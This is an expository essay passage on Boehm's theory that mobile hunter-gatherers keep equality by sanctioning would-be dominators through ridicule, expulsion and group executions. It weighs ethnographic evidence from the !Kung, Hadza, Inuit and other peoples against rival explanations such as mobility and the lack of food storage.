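Expulsion also requires wide agreement, which the Ju/'hoansi usually avoided. Everyone present joined in only 43 of the 128 cases in which a group punished someone. In the other cases, some people sat quietly or talked about something else, partly so that the target would have enough friends left to remain in the camp. Wiessner never saw anyone punished for staying out. In 19 of the 43 unanimous cases, however, the speakers wanted to expel someone or depose a leader. Boehm's claim that the coalition has to include nearly everyone therefore seems truer of these severe measures than of everyday criticism.

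A group with a recognized leader can also depose him without expelling him. The Assiniboin of the northern Plains could overthrow a chief who was unusually mean or stingy, and their chief tended to be the poorest man in camp. In Alaska, whaling crews replaced a boat leader after a season without a kill, but they were judging his results rather than enforcing equality.

Attempts to depose a leader can also fail. In the late 1990s some residents of a Ju/'hoan village tried to remove their leader, a man who had married into the group and risen through his skill as a hunter, healer, musician and mediator. As he grew older he became selfish, and people accused him of hiding things from them. Much of the talk was about the tea and sugar he consumed in secret. But whenever his reputation was about to hit a new low, he killed a large animal and shared it out, or gave a brilliant performance for tourists,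 and regained his influence. His close relatives sided with him enough to strain relations in the village, and people shared less. He died before his opponents could depose him, but he had kept his position only by repeatedly giving them what they wanted from a leader.

### Why field reports undercount leveling

Boehm had to read scores of books and articles on foragers to find a few dozen usable reports of people sanctioning an upstart. He thinks such reports are rare mainly because most leveling happens early and quietly. When a man starts to push others around, someone greets him coolly or makes a joke, and he backs down. An anthropologist who stays for a year or two may never see a serious confrontation. Most anthropologists have also come to study something else and speak the language imperfectly, and some earlier ones preferred to see harmony.

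Boehm himself once failed to read such a signal. In 1961 he was interviewing medicine men among the Navajo, who by then were herders but still lived in small egalitarian groups. His interpreter's uncle, a medicine man, had agreed to tell him something important. Boehm gave him a watermelon about ten minutes after arriving, which was far too pushy by Navajo standards. The pleasantries went on for much longer than usual, and then the interpreter said it was time to go. Boehm could tell that something was wrong but not what, until the interpreter explained his mistake as they drove away. He went back several times, but the uncle was never at home.

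Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) found the same gap in a broader survey, *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*. They searched one main ethnographic document for each of 131 societies and found physical punishment in 38 percent of the documents, fines and other material penalties in 35 percent, execution in 34 percent, and damage to a person's reputation in only 25 percent. It is unlikely that people executed offenders in more societies than they spoke ill of them. The researchers think ethnographers often don't hear about attacks on someone's reputation because people make them in private. Longer documents also contained more evidence of every kind of punishment. Wiessner, who wrote down ordinary conversations as she heard them, found some form of punishment in more than half of them.

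Garfield and colleagues found reputational punishment more often in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food. They had expected it to be more common in large, stratified societies, where they thought a bad reputation would do more harm. The finding fits only loosely with what Lee and Wiessner saw in the Kalahari. Many of the 131 societies were not foragers, and the researchers looked for punishment of adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of religious or food rules, not of bossiness.

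## Killing by the group

Sometimes a band is too frightened of a repeat killer or a shaman to use milder sanctions. Boehm found that this happens to mobile foragers regularly, though not often. He treats such a period as a temporary return to an ordinary dominance hierarchy. The reverse dominance hierarchy would be over if the man stayed on top for life, passed his position to a successor, and people came to think this was right. Boehm found no nomadic foragers among whom this had happened. He did find one bully whose band apparently never stopped him, a physically powerful shaman in Greenland. Early Scandinavian explorers reported that he killed repeatedly while the rest of his group treated him with great "respect." Boehm acknowledges that such a case bears on whether his theory is false, but the explorers did not stay long and may have left before the others acted.

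Most killings in forager bands are unrelated to leveling. Boehm distinguishes four kinds. A man may kill another in a quarrel, typically over adultery, and he usually leaves the band before the victim's relatives can get to him. A relative may kill the killer in revenge. A bully, who may be psychotic, may kill more than once and stay in the band, where everyone fears him. The group may then decide to kill the bully.

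Only the group's killing of a bully counts as leveling, because the group does it to stop him from dominating the others. A bully's own killings add to his power. A jealous husband or an avenging brother is not usually trying to control the band, and neither is his victim, so these killings leave the balance of power much as it was. Foragers strongly disapprove of any killing within the band, but they seldom punish quarrel and revenge killings as a group. Boehm regards a killing agreed to by the whole band as an informal kind of capital punishment.

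### Choosing the executioner

The men who decide to kill a bully worry that he may kill whoever attacks him, and that an angry relative may feel obliged to avenge his death, which could start a feud.

Inuit bands often tried to prevent feuds by having a relative of the condemned man kill him. Boehm takes this from E. Adamson Hoebel, an anthropologist who studied the law of stateless societies. According to Hoebel, Inuit communities executed repeat murderers before contact with Europeans. The group secretly agreed on the killing and carefully chose the executioner, usually a male relative of the target. The dead man's close kin would have had the duty to avenge him, but they were unlikely to take revenge on one of their own. The same reasoning applies in larger societies where clans feud. If an outsider kills an aggressive man, the man's clan is likely to retaliate, but according to the extracts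 from Boehm's article in P2P Foundation, his own clan can kill him without provoking further killing.

A relative who agrees to kill the man also shows that at least some of his family no longer support him. So finding an executioner may have helped a band learn whether it was united.

It is not certain how united these bands were. Boehm says the reports don't always specify that the whole group took part in the decision, although they usually imply it strongly. Graburn, in *Eskimo Law in Light of Self- and Group-interest*, found that the literature on Inuit law was full of contradictions, including about whether the whole community took part in judging offenders. But he thought the well-known accounts were all substantially accurate. If so, Inuit practice probably varied, and the secret, unanimous decision was one version of it.

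The Iliaura of central Australia had outsiders kill a troublemaker for them. Spencer and Gillen reported in *The Native Tribes of North Central Australia* (1899) that people in the region had no idea of natural death and thought each death had to be avenged by another. A group that had lost someone might therefore send out a vengeance party. When a party of Aranda men came looking for a victim, the Iliaura handed over a quarrelsome man who was strong in magic. Boehm explains that people who do this make it clear that they will not retaliate if the visitors kill that man.

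The other worry is that the man will fight back, which is a reason to take him by surprise. According to Woodburn, the Hadza could ambush him or attack him while he slept.

Some bullies are killed without a decision by the group. Peter Freuchen, who married an Inuit woman and lived in the Arctic, knew some of the men in an Inuit colony of outcasts. One of them took another man's wife and taunted the husband about it. He then took a second man's wife and forbade her husband even to speak to her. Eventually one of the two husbands and another man killed him.

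Boehm tells this story to show how a despot can arise among men who are used to violence. It also shows how hard it is to tell leveling from revenge. The husband had an obvious personal grievance. If his partner had none, the two men formed a small coalition against a bully. But there is no sign that the rest of the colony had agreed to the killing or even knew of the plan.

### Two !Kung killers

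The best-known description of a group execution is in Lee's *The Dobe Ju hoansi* (2016). In the 1940s a !Kung man named /Twi had killed two men, one of them in a spear fight. The community then united against him, which Lee says was rare, and ambushed him in daylight. The first attack only wounded him, and he killed a third man and wounded a woman. As he lay dying, all the men shot him with poisoned arrows until, as one of them told Lee, "he looked like a porcupine." After he died, the women and men stabbed his body with spears.

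The !Kung's arrow poison works slowly, which may have contributed to the injuries. It takes 12 to 24 hours to kill a 200-kilogram antelope. A man weighs far less, but he may still have time to shoot back. Boehm describes the attack as impromptu and blames the lack of planning.

Lee thinks that by stabbing the body everyone symbolically shared responsibility for the death. The !Kung may also have prevented a feud by involving everybody, where an Inuit band involved only a kinsman, because a relative who wanted revenge could not have singled out one killer. Lee compared the scene to a state because people with no government had briefly taken on the power of life and death.

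Another killer, Gau, whom Lee calls "an unpopular man," was much harder to get rid of. In the 1930s he speared a man from /Gausha. When his enemies attacked him in retaliation, he killed a second man. They attacked again, and he killed a third. That day the attackers killed two members of Gau's group, one of them a woman who was a bystander, but they failed to kill Gau. In the 1940s a young man who did not belong to the /Gausha groups finally killed him in a sneak attack.

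Five other people died in the attacks on /Twi and Gau. These deaths are hard to reconcile with the claim in *The moral consequences of social selection* (Boehm 2014) that people who punish as a group lose very little by it. That is probably true when a man kills his sleeping brother, but the losses were high in both of these cases. The attack on Gau was also less like a band punishing one of its members than the attack on /Twi was. Gau's enemies were feuding with him and the people around him, and attacking a man whose own group still supports him is closer to a small war than an execution.

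### How many killings were executions?

Lee collected 22 cases of homicide that occurred among the !Kung between 1920 and 1955. He describes four of them as executions. All 25 killers were men, as were 19 of the 22 victims, and 15 of the deaths occurred in feuds. Peaceful Societies, a website that summarizes Lee's earlier book on the !Kung, reports that most of the homicides came from sudden fights and only five were premeditated. If so, executions made up most of the planned killings.

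But not all four killings were directed at bullies. In one case, a man had died in a fight, and the next day an ally of his son walked into the killer's camp and killed an older man instead of the killer. People held the older man responsible for starting the fight, and by general agreement his supporters did not resist. Lee thinks the purpose was to make peace by settling the score, so that the survivors could stop worrying about retaliation. It may not have mattered whether the older man had ever bullied anyone.

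A much larger dataset suggests that executions are rarer. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) examined whether foragers were warlike by recording every killing in the main early ethnographic sources for 21 mobile forager societies, selected from a standard worldwide sample. Of 148 lethal events, only three, or 2 percent, were executions within a group. Half arose from personal disputes, such as fights over a woman or revenge against a particular killer. The Tiwi of Australia accounted for 69 events, none of them executions within the group, and excluding them raises the share of executions to 3.8 percent.

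The gap between 18 percent and 2 percent partly reflects how the researchers looked for killings. Fry and Söderberg's sources for the !Kung contained four lethal events. Lee, who asked about killings persistently, found 22, so general ethnographies evidently miss many deaths. Classification may also contribute to the gap. Fry and Söderberg classified 17 events as revenge against a particular killer, but a band might have approved or even arranged some of these killings without an early ethnographer knowing.

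Neither number gives the rate for foragers in general, but both indicate that foragers kill one another mostly in quarrels and feuds. This is consistent with Boehm's view, since he expects execution to be a last resort.

For his 2012 book *Moral Origins*, Boehm surveyed 50 societies of mobile hunter-gatherers that he considered similar to those of the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. In 24 of them (48 percent), ethnographers reported that the group had killed someone for an offense. Garfield and colleagues found a somewhat lower rate, 34 percent, in a sample that included many farmers and herders. There were 45 reports from Boehm's 24 societies, because some executed people for more than one kind of offense. Boehm reprinted his count in a 2014 article, which argues that such punishment shaped human nature.

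| Offense | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidating the group by sorcery | 11 | 24% |
| Repeated murder | 5 | 11% |
| Acting as a tyrant in some other way | 3 | 7% |
| Psychotic aggression | 2 | 4% |
| Incest, adultery or premarital sex | 6 | 13% |
| Endangering the group by breaking a taboo | 5 | 11% |
| Theft | 1 | 2% |
| Cheating when sharing meat | 1 | 2% |
| Betraying the group to outsiders | 2 | 4% |
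| Other "serious" or "shocking" offenses | 2 | 4% |
| Offense not specified | 7 | 16% |

These are shares of reports, not victims. A society that had executed ten sorcerers and one thief would add one report to the sorcery row and one to the theft row. The table therefore shows which offenses foragers are known to kill for, but not how many of those killed were bullies.

Boehm adds up the first four rows and concludes that intimidating the group was by far the most common capital offense, with 21 of the 45 reports. Theft is nearly absent, even though all ten of the societies he examined more closely punished it in some way. Only about half of the ten punished lying and cheating. Bands can presumably deal with a thief by shaming or shunning him, since he is less likely than a repeat killer to murder someone who complains.

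Ethnographic reports on a society typically cover only about a century and are never complete. Boehm predicts that reports covering ten thousand years would show that every society of mobile foragers had executed a bully. The prediction is plausible, since even a small band would produce a few very violent men in that time, but nobody can check it. The lack of reported executions in the other 26 societies could mean that executions were rare, that people concealed them, or that the ethnographer never asked.

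### Were the sorcerers bullies?

More than half of Boehm's 21 reports of intimidation involve sorcery, so their value as evidence depends on whether the accused were really intimidating anyone. Some probably were. Asen Balikci, who studied the Netsilik Inuit of Arctic Canada, described a shaman who was asked to stop a violent snowstorm. The shaman announced that his helping spirit needed to have sex with two girls, using his body. The father of one girl agreed. The husband of the other refused, saying that spirits cannot copulate with mortals. Balikci's informants said that a shaman who wanted a woman was likely to threaten her with illness. A man who used his supposed powers this way was dominating people, whether or not he believed in them.

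Balikci also reported a case from central Canada in which people thought an old woman had used sorcery against a man who had rejected her. When the man died, they killed her and her sons. She is much harder to see as an upstart, and may have been just a convenient person to blame. The stated reason for killing the sons was that they had practiced sorcery too, but their deaths would also have removed the men most likely to avenge her.

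Boehm was more cautious about such cases in the 1990s, when he set aside the Gebusi killings of sorcerers. He noted that in most cultures where people execute witches, the accused tend to be stingy or overly aggressive. This suggests that the people accused of sorcery are often those a band would want to restrain anyway. But it does not show that the killers intended to restrain them, which his definition of a reverse dominance hierarchy requires.

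If none of the sorcery cases count as leveling, only the 10 reports about bullies do, or 22 percent of the 45. If all the sorcery cases count, the share is 47 percent. The true share is probably in between, and some of the seven unspecified offenses could push it higher. Even the lower figure exceeds the 13 percent for sexual offenses, so Boehm is right that foragers execute people for domineering behavior. But they also kill people whose offense had little to do with power. In Alaska, according to the anthropologist Edward Weyer, Inuit communities put people to death for witchcraft, a brutal temperament or a penchant for adultery. Boehm thinks adultery probably had fewer political consequences than the other two.

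### Memories of executions, and colonial courts

Much of the evidence for group executions consists of stories that people told an anthropologist years later. Lee came to the Kalahari in 1963, when /Twi had been dead for about two decades. He had expected the people there to be peaceful, partly because of Elizabeth Marshall Thomas's 1959 book about them, *The Harmless People*. Then he noticed that they dated events by remarks such as "the year that /Gau killed Kashe." He began asking about homicides, and people gradually and reluctantly told him about them. Most had happened 20 to 40 years earlier.

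The count of executions could be too high or too low. People are more likely to remember a killing in which the whole camp took part than a sudden brawl, so executions may be overrepresented. But people may also hide an execution from an outsider who could tell the police. The stories are also one-sided. The survivors had good reason to remember /Twi as a menace, because otherwise they had helped to murder a neighbor, and nobody recorded what his friends thought. But the story includes a botched attack that left another man dead, which makes the attackers look bad and the story more credible.

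Colonial governments treated killing as a crime even when a band had agreed to it. Inuit in the western Canadian Arctic killed a number of outsiders in incidents that began in 1912. *To Make These Tribes Understand* (Coates and Morrison, 1998) examines the third of these cases, in which Alikomiak and Tatamigana became the first Inuit whom Canada tried and executed for murder. The case showed that an Inuit man could be executed for killing someone, although it concerned outsiders and not a band's execution of a bully.

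News of the police also affected killings among the Inuit. An article in Nunatsiaq News describes how Igsivalitaq, who had murdered a man in a fit of temper, fled to the mountains near Pelly Bay with his wife and son when he learned that the police had set up a post at Chesterfield Inlet. A few years later, the explorer Knud Rasmussen had to find him. Rasmussen's two Inuit guides, one of whom had married the victim's widow, were afraid that Igsivalitaq would take them for police agents and shoot them on sight. Igsivalitaq seems to have been a hot-tempered man who killed once, not a tyrant, but his story shows that people now expected a distant government to pursue a killer.

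Boehm thinks colonial interference, or the threat of it, may help explain why ethnographers reported so few executions. He suspects it discouraged Aboriginal people in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, from killing aggressive men who tried to dominate them, as they traditionally had. If he is right, anthropologists mostly arrived after the practice had declined, and their reports understate how common it used to be. The argument is reasonable, but one could use it to excuse almost any lack of evidence.

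From 1946 on, the authorities jailed several !Kung men for killings. In 1948 the Tswana, the dominant people of the area, appointed a headman named Isak Utugile, who held a court at !Kangwa. The court became very popular with the !Kung, who began taking their serious disputes there. Lee thinks they were relieved not to have to settle such matters themselves under the threat of retaliation. After 1955 the Dobe area had no homicides until the 1970s. So the !Kung stopped executing people partly because someone else could now deal with a dangerous man, and not only because they feared prison.

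Lee warns against giving outside law too much credit, since two of the 22 homicides he recorded took place in the area after Utugile's appointment. A prison sentence did not always satisfy the victim's family. In the 1950s Gau's younger brother fought another man, whose wife died in the fight. The brother went to jail for her death in what is now Namibia. After he had served his sentence, her relatives met him on the road home and killed him.

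## Whether leveling causes equality

Mobile foragers punish men who try to dominate them, and they have no chiefs who can give orders. The punishment may not be the reason for the lack of chiefs. Boehm's claim that it is rests on four premises:

1. People are disposed to dominate one another, so a hierarchy will form if nobody prevents it.
2. Mobile forager bands generally sanction members who try to dominate.
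3. They do this on purpose, in order to remain equals.
4. The sanctions work well enough to explain the equality that anthropologists have observed.

The argument fails if any of these is false. If few people wanted to dominate, the sanctions would have little to prevent. And if people who own almost nothing and can leave whenever they like would be equal anyway, the sanctions would be real but unnecessary.

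### Do people want to dominate?

Boehm concedes that this premise may be hard to refute, especially for anyone who insists on waiting for geneticists to find the genes responsible, but he defends it as the most plausible reading of the evidence. If the same disposition underlies ape hierarchies, forager bands and kingdoms, hierarchy could return quickly after farming began because the wish for it had never gone away. But people in kingdoms grow up surrounded by superiors, so they might instead learn to want rank.

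Forager households provide closer evidence. In many bands, a man who would never give his neighbor an order gives orders to his children and often to his wife. Boehm thinks such men are careful to change their manner between home and band, and that seeing domination at home reminds everyone what it would be like in the band. If foragers had no wish to dominate, it would be odd for men to do so at home, where other men don't interfere. A skeptic could reply that parents everywhere direct their children, and that a husband's authority may come from custom.

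Boehm also doubts that modest leaders are modest by nature. Foragers on several continents want leaders who are generous and even-tempered, and ethnographers often report that leaders behave this way. But a band has only half a dozen or so men to choose from, and few of them can have been born with such a character. Boehm thinks many leaders had learned to act this way because they wanted to lead. Arapaho chiefs hated the humility their people expected of them at home.

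The Lanoh of Malaysia, who foraged and traded, resettled in larger communities in the late twentieth century. Dallos (2011), cited by Thomson and colleagues, found that competition for leadership then increased and elders began to assert more influence over younger men and women. Human nature cannot have changed in a few decades, so the Lanoh probably had some appetite for power before they settled. The elders justified their influence as necessary for the community's cohesion and security, so larger settlements may have created a need for leaders as well as an opportunity to lead.

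### How Boehm looked for leveling

Boehm used any source with useful information on whether ordinary members of a group had tried to stop someone from dominating them, rather than drawing a sample of societies. He estimated that he covered about half of the ethnography available in English or French, and he favored the better works. To guard against bias, he also looked for small societies in which one person held substantial authority.

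A search like this can show that leveling happens and what forms it takes, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many bands gave in to an upstart without an ethnographer recording it. Boehm admits that his few dozen reports are not enough for statistics, or even for comparing regions. He justifies his conclusions by saying that no other evidence was available.

He found clear cases of foragers deliberately restraining upstarts in Africa, Asia, Australia and both Americas, but his reports of execution came from only three continents and his reports of desertion from only two. He believes the whole pattern is universal among mobile foragers, or at least very widespread, but only the claim that it is very widespread has much support.

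Boehm proposed an indirect test, because ethnographers write more about punishment for theft, incest and similar offenses than about punishment for bossiness. If foragers everywhere gossip about, ridicule, shun, expel and execute people for such offenses, they probably treat upstarts the same way. Garfield and colleagues' coded sample of 131 societies provides something fairly close to this test. It doesn't show that these punishments are universal, since even the most common type appeared in well under half of the documents.

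That result does not refute Boehm either, because many of those societies were not foragers and a single document can easily miss a practice. The test is also logically weak, because punishment for one offense is uncertain evidence of punishment for another. For example, a camp that readily shames a thief may be too frightened to shame a killer.

Thomson and colleagues compared four African groups more systematically, but their comparison has its own selection problem. They chose the groups partly because these peoples had been so important to theories of forager equality. Many of the ethnographers also knew one another's ideas, and an ethnographer is more likely to report a leveling practice than the lack of one. Ethnographers can also overstate hierarchy. Lorna Marshall, who studied the !Kung in the 1950s, at first credited one of their traditional figures with a headman's authority, which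 he did not have.

### Do foragers mean to stay equal?

Tomazo, one of the !Kung, told Lee that they insult a hunter's meat to keep a young man from thinking of himself as a chief, so at least some leveling is deliberate. Julian Steward, a pioneering anthropologist of bands, had treated values as a by-product of more basic forces. Boehm replies that an egalitarian ethos affects what people do, because they learn from it which behavior to watch for and it gives them a reason to act together against that behavior.

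But foragers may want something narrower than equality, such as enough meat and freedom from orders. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) bases its account on motives of this kind. It defines an egalitarian society as one whose circumstances allow most individuals to secure their own resource access, status and autonomy. People in such a society would end up fairly equal even if none of them valued equality for its own sake.

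An experiment with the Hadza supports this view of their motives. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) tested whether foragers have an intrinsic desire for fairness. They asked 117 adults to divide food between themselves and an unspecified campmate. Some started with more than the campmate and others with less. PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* explains that most earlier experiments had let people give but not take. The researchers allowed both because many foragers practice demand sharing, in which people with little ask for a share and those with more find it hard to refuse.

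The researchers interviewed people from nine camps in private and told them their choices would be anonymous. Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers* reports that only 40.9 percent of those who started with more banana chips gave any away. Smith and colleagues concluded that the Hadza object to inequality mainly when they themselves have less.

Because the interviews were private, participants could keep their chips without anyone complaining. In a camp, everyone can see who has food and ask for some, so the experiment shows how people behave without that usual pressure. Boehm holds that people like getting ahead and resent others who do, and most of these Hadza behaved roughly that way. Their behavior is harder to explain if foragers share mainly from a love of fairness. Still, wanting more banana chips is very different from wanting to command one's neighbors.

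The experiment also doesn't show whether people act as a group, which is where Boehm's theory differs from Erdal and Whiten's counterdominance. Foragers seem to differ on this. Thomson and colleagues concluded that people in all three of their immediate-return groups formed coalitions to suppress hierarchy. Their evidence is strongest for the Mbuti and the San, the family of Kalahari peoples that includes the !Kung. Among the Mbuti, anyone may stand in the middle of the camp and harangue the others, and an offender finds it especially mortifying to be named or pointed at.

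The Hadza act more independently. Woodburn wrote that they had no procedure for reaching joint decisions, and Hadza bullies are restrained largely because other men have poisoned arrows too. The evidence on the Hadza is thin, however. Thomson and colleagues had 33 usable paragraphs about them, compared with 160 about the Mbuti and 307 about the San. Stibbard-Hawkes, who has worked with the Hadza, has seen them deliberate as a group and thinks Woodburn may have overstated the point. Even so, the Hadza are among the most egalitarian people anthropologists know, and they show less sign of collective leveling than the !Kung. Individual resistance may therefore be enough to keep some bands equal.

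### Do the sanctions work?

Boehm said that a mobile band that permanently succumbed to an upstart would count against his view that leveling is so effective. The Greenland shaman is the closest case he found. Boehm surmised that someone eventually dealt with the man, or that the Greenland Inuit were for some reason exceptional. The first guess assumes that leveling works, which is the claim in dispute. But Boehm also said he would be happy to learn of a band that had succumbed for good, because it might explain how a few foraging peoples came to have powerful chiefs.

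The test is easier to pass than it looks, because a band could spend decades under one bully after another without counting against Boehm, as long as each eventually fell. The test also cannot distinguish his explanation from its rivals. If moving camp were enough to keep people equal, there would still be no mobile band with a ruler for life. So the failure to find one is evidence that mobile foragers are equal, but not that leveling is the cause.

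Cases of temporary domination are more informative. /Twi's neighbors moved camp, shared their meat and had little property, yet he remained a danger to them until they ambushed him. In this case, at least, it took collective action to protect people from a violent man, because the !Kung way of life had not done so. Similar evidence about men who were merely bossy is harder to find, because they usually back down early or may never have had much chance of success.

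It is also unclear how much equality there is to explain. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden argue that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven respects:

- physical abilities and skills
- social connections
- leadership
- gender
- age and knowledge
- possessions and rights to land
- reproduction

Most of these inequalities do not contradict Boehm, who set out to explain why household heads do not rule one another. But they show that leveling leaves much inequality in place.

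If leveling were completely effective, a good hunter would gain nothing from his reputation. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that Hadza men with better hunting reputations had younger wives. But the link between hunting and reproductive success is less clear among the Hadza and the Batek of Malaysia than in many other small societies. Among the Batek, neither how much food people brought in nor how readily they shared was a good predictor of how many children they had. Leveling may therefore reduce the rewards of being a good hunter without removing them, although food sharing could have the same effect even if nobody tried to humble good hunters.

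In *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary on Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's article, Meliou and Ramoglou object that favorable circumstances do not help everyone equally. They argue that a person's combination of social positions affects how well he or she can use the processes that keep people equal. A young wife, for instance, may find it harder than an older man to move to another camp, or to criticize someone and be heard. This matters for leveling because a coalition that only some people can influence will tend to restrain the behavior that bothers those people.

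David Graeber and David Wengrow go further and doubt that "egalitarian society" has a clear meaning. Laws (2022) notes in *Egalitarianism* that even the people anthropologists study disagree about what being equal means. Thomson and colleagues answer that the same practices, such as demand sharing and consensus, recur among peoples with no recent common ancestry. This is a reasonable defense of the concept, and it shifts attention from how equal people are to what they do about inequality.

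### Mobility, storage and property

Boehm wrote in 1999 that nobody had yet shown that any single cause other than leveling was sufficient to reverse human dominance hierarchies. But several causes might do it together, and the best way to separate them is to compare peoples who have some of these causes but not others.

| People | Way of life | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foragers who moved camp every few weeks and have little to inherit | No leaders with authority |
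| Datoga, Tanzania | Herders who may also move often, but who inherit property | Formal leaders, including heads of households |
| Okiek, Kenya and Tanzania | Foragers and honey traders who inherit hives and rights to honey | Councils, but no chief |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Foragers and gardeners who move less than most foragers | Decisions by consensus |
| Kwakiutl, Northwest Coast, and Calusa, Florida | Relatively settled foragers | Hierarchy |
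| Tolowa and Coastal Yurok, Pacific coast | Foragers in year-round villages who stored food | Weak leaders |

The Datoga show that moving often is not enough to keep people equal. They live alongside the Hadza, trade with them and sometimes marry them, yet first-born sons of Datoga household heads inherit formal leadership roles, and some men have many more wives than others. Datoga families own property worth inheriting. They move, but household members tend to stay together, so a young man has fewer chances to leave his elders than a Hadza man has to leave a disagreeable neighbor. The freedom to change companions may be what keeps people equal, and frequent moves do not always provide it.

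Boehm finds the contrast between two settled forager peoples, the Kwakiutl and the Tolowa, more useful. Some foragers who stored food and lived in year-round villages, including the Kwakiutl, had social classes and leaders with real authority, and ethnographers reported no egalitarian ethos among them. The Tolowa and the Coastal Yurok also had villages and stores but kept their leaders weak. So storing food makes hierarchy possible but not inevitable. The Yokuts of California were in between. They were largely settled and rather hierarchical but kept an egalitarian ethos, and if a chief made unfair decisions, they ignored him and turned to another.

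Leveling could explain why the Tolowa stayed equal, but that leaves open why the Kwakiutl stopped leveling. Boehm has no firm answer. A simple explanation is that a chief who controls a village's food can reward his supporters and punish his critics, so opposing him becomes more dangerous. Ronay (2025) makes a related argument in *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* that strong individuals gain from dominance where food is concentrated in places they can hold, but gain little where it is scattered. He thinks this is why male chimpanzees, who feed in rich patches, fight over rank more than bonobos, whose food is more evenly spread. Hadza men cannot hoard food and have to share their meat, so they have little to gain by dominating one another.

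Ronay's explanation does not fully replace Boehm's, because people enforce the rule that a hunter must share. A large carcass is concentrated food that a strong man could seize. High-ranking chimpanzees take most of the meat, and a Hadza hunter would presumably do the same if his campmates let him.

Aboriginal foragers in Australia were mobile, but older men often had more authority than a !Kung headman. Among the Pintupi of the Western Desert, a man was expected to put himself forward and take responsibility as he aged, and elders were supposed to look after others. The extracts from Boehm's 1993 article that P2P Foundation reprints cite two anthropologists, Sharp and Tonkinson, who thought that kinship kept this authority from turning into a general hierarchy, because each person had to defer to some relatives and could dominate others.

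If they were right, Aboriginal groups could have lacked an alpha without anybody intending it. But the Pintupi also restrained leaders deliberately. They accepted an elder who took charge on their behalf, but objected when he stopped consulting them. The anthropologist Fred Myers describes the leader of one small community who began making decisions on his own and seemed to think he was better than the others. People turned against him and then criticized him openly. When he died in the middle of a ceremony, they assumed his conduct had provoked someone to use sorcery against him.

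Changes within a single people also suggest that mobility matters. As some !Kung settled in one place, they developed centralized leadership and differences in wealth. Among the Tsimane, closer ties to the market went along with more conflict and more unequal political influence, though the Tsimane still penalize boasting and stinginess. These changes weaken any claim that an egalitarian ethos alone keeps a group equal.

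However, they do not show that mobility works without leveling. Boehm counts leaving a bully as a sanction, so a group that stops moving loses one way to restrain him. Similarly, the Mbuti withhold meat from antisocial people, and someone who can store his own food has less reason to fear this. Mobility and the lack of stores therefore seem to contribute to equality in two ways, by giving an upstart less to control and by making it easier for others to resist him. Leveling appears to account for the rest, and it can sometimes preserve equality after both conditions are gone.

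### When followers want a dominant leader

People do not always resist a dominant leader. Ronay reviews experiments in which people supported dominant leaders more strongly after researchers made them think about terrorist attacks or civil conflict. Other studies found the same preference during real conflict between groups and during economic uncertainty. When people feel threatened, they seem to care more about what a forceful leader could do to their enemies than about what he could do to them.

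This could help explain why some settled foragers accepted chiefs. Villages that store food have something to defend, and the Lanoh elders gave security as one reason for their growing influence. Boehm also allows that a band at war may give someone temporary authority. But the participants in these experiments already lived in states with police and elections, and saying they would support a dominant candidate is different from submitting to a neighbor who could take their food.

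To study how voters respond to overconfidence, Ronay and his colleagues also simulated a series of elections, using preferences they had sampled from American voters. The candidates displayed more and more confidence, and as the less competent ones made up for their weaknesses this way, the most competent candidate became less likely to win. Ronay concludes that the quality of leaders will tend to fall as long as voters do not punish boasting. The !Kung punish it by requiring a hunter to belittle his own kill. The simulation suggests that ridicule, besides preventing domination, makes people judge a man by what he has done, because nobody can gain influence by boasting. It does not show that this custom gives the !Kung better leaders.

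### Do living foragers represent the Pleistocene?

Even if leveling keeps today's mobile foragers equal, it may not have done so for most of human history. Boehm assumes that people were egalitarian for thousands of generations before hierarchical societies appeared. His main reason is that every small nomadic band he knows of has an egalitarian ethos, whatever continent it lives on, and a pattern that widespread is probably old. But the inference works only if most people in the Pleistocene lived in small nomadic bands.

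Singh and Glowacki reject this assumption and object to treating recent foragers as stand-ins for Pleistocene people. They propose replacing the standard picture, which they call the "nomadic-egalitarian model", with a "diverse histories model", in which settled and stratified groups were more common before farming than anthropologists have tended to think. Foragers on a rich coast or river might have had good reason to stay put and store food, as the peoples of the Northwest Coast did.

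Archaeologists have found settled foragers with food stores and marked differences in status, so such societies certainly existed before farming in some places. It is much harder to say how common they were in the more distant past, because the sea has risen by more than 100 meters since the coldest part of the last ice age, covering many of the coasts where people might have settled. The lack of known early villages is therefore only weak evidence that there were none, though it does not suggest that there were many.

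*The Evolution of Equality* (McCall and Widerquist 2015) describes how anthropologists came to doubt that modern foragers represent a single ancestral way of life. Some revisionists stressed foragers' long history of contact with their neighbors, while others became more interested in how much foragers differ from one another. Neither point rules out leveling in the Pleistocene. If Pleistocene societies were as varied as Singh and Glowacki think, some may have restrained upstarts while others had chiefs, and Boehm's explanation would apply only to the first kind. That would weaken his broader argument that leveling shaped human nature, which requires leveling to have been common for a very long time.

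In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), Graeber and Wengrow argue that the same people could alternate between hierarchy and equality. They take several of their examples from earlier anthropologists. Among the Nambikwara of Brazil, chiefs gave orders during the dry season, when people split into small foraging bands. In the rainy season, when people lived in villages and grew crops, the same chiefs had to rely on persuasion. Some Inuit spent the summer in small groups under a senior man's authority and the winter in larger settlements where they shared much more. On the Great Plains, the Cheyenne and Lakota appointed police who could whip or fine people during the bison hunt but lost this power when the season ended.

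The Nambikwara and Inuit examples are especially hard for Boehm to explain because authority was stronger when people were on the move. He could answer that the Inuit elder ruled his own relatives, a kind of authority Boehm's theory leaves aside, and that the Nambikwara gardened for part of the year. The Plains police fit his theory more easily. They used force on behalf of the whole group and could not keep their power, so they resemble a reverse dominance hierarchy with appointed enforcers.

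Graeber and Wengrow agree with Boehm that people who live as equals do so deliberately. They criticize him for supposing that nearly everyone made the same choice until about 12,000 years ago. If people understood equality and hierarchy well enough to switch between them with the seasons, some might have chosen hierarchy for longer than a season. Boehm can point out that the mobile foragers in his survey consistently rejected hierarchy, but ethnographers observed all of them within the last few centuries.

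## When the many can defeat the strongest

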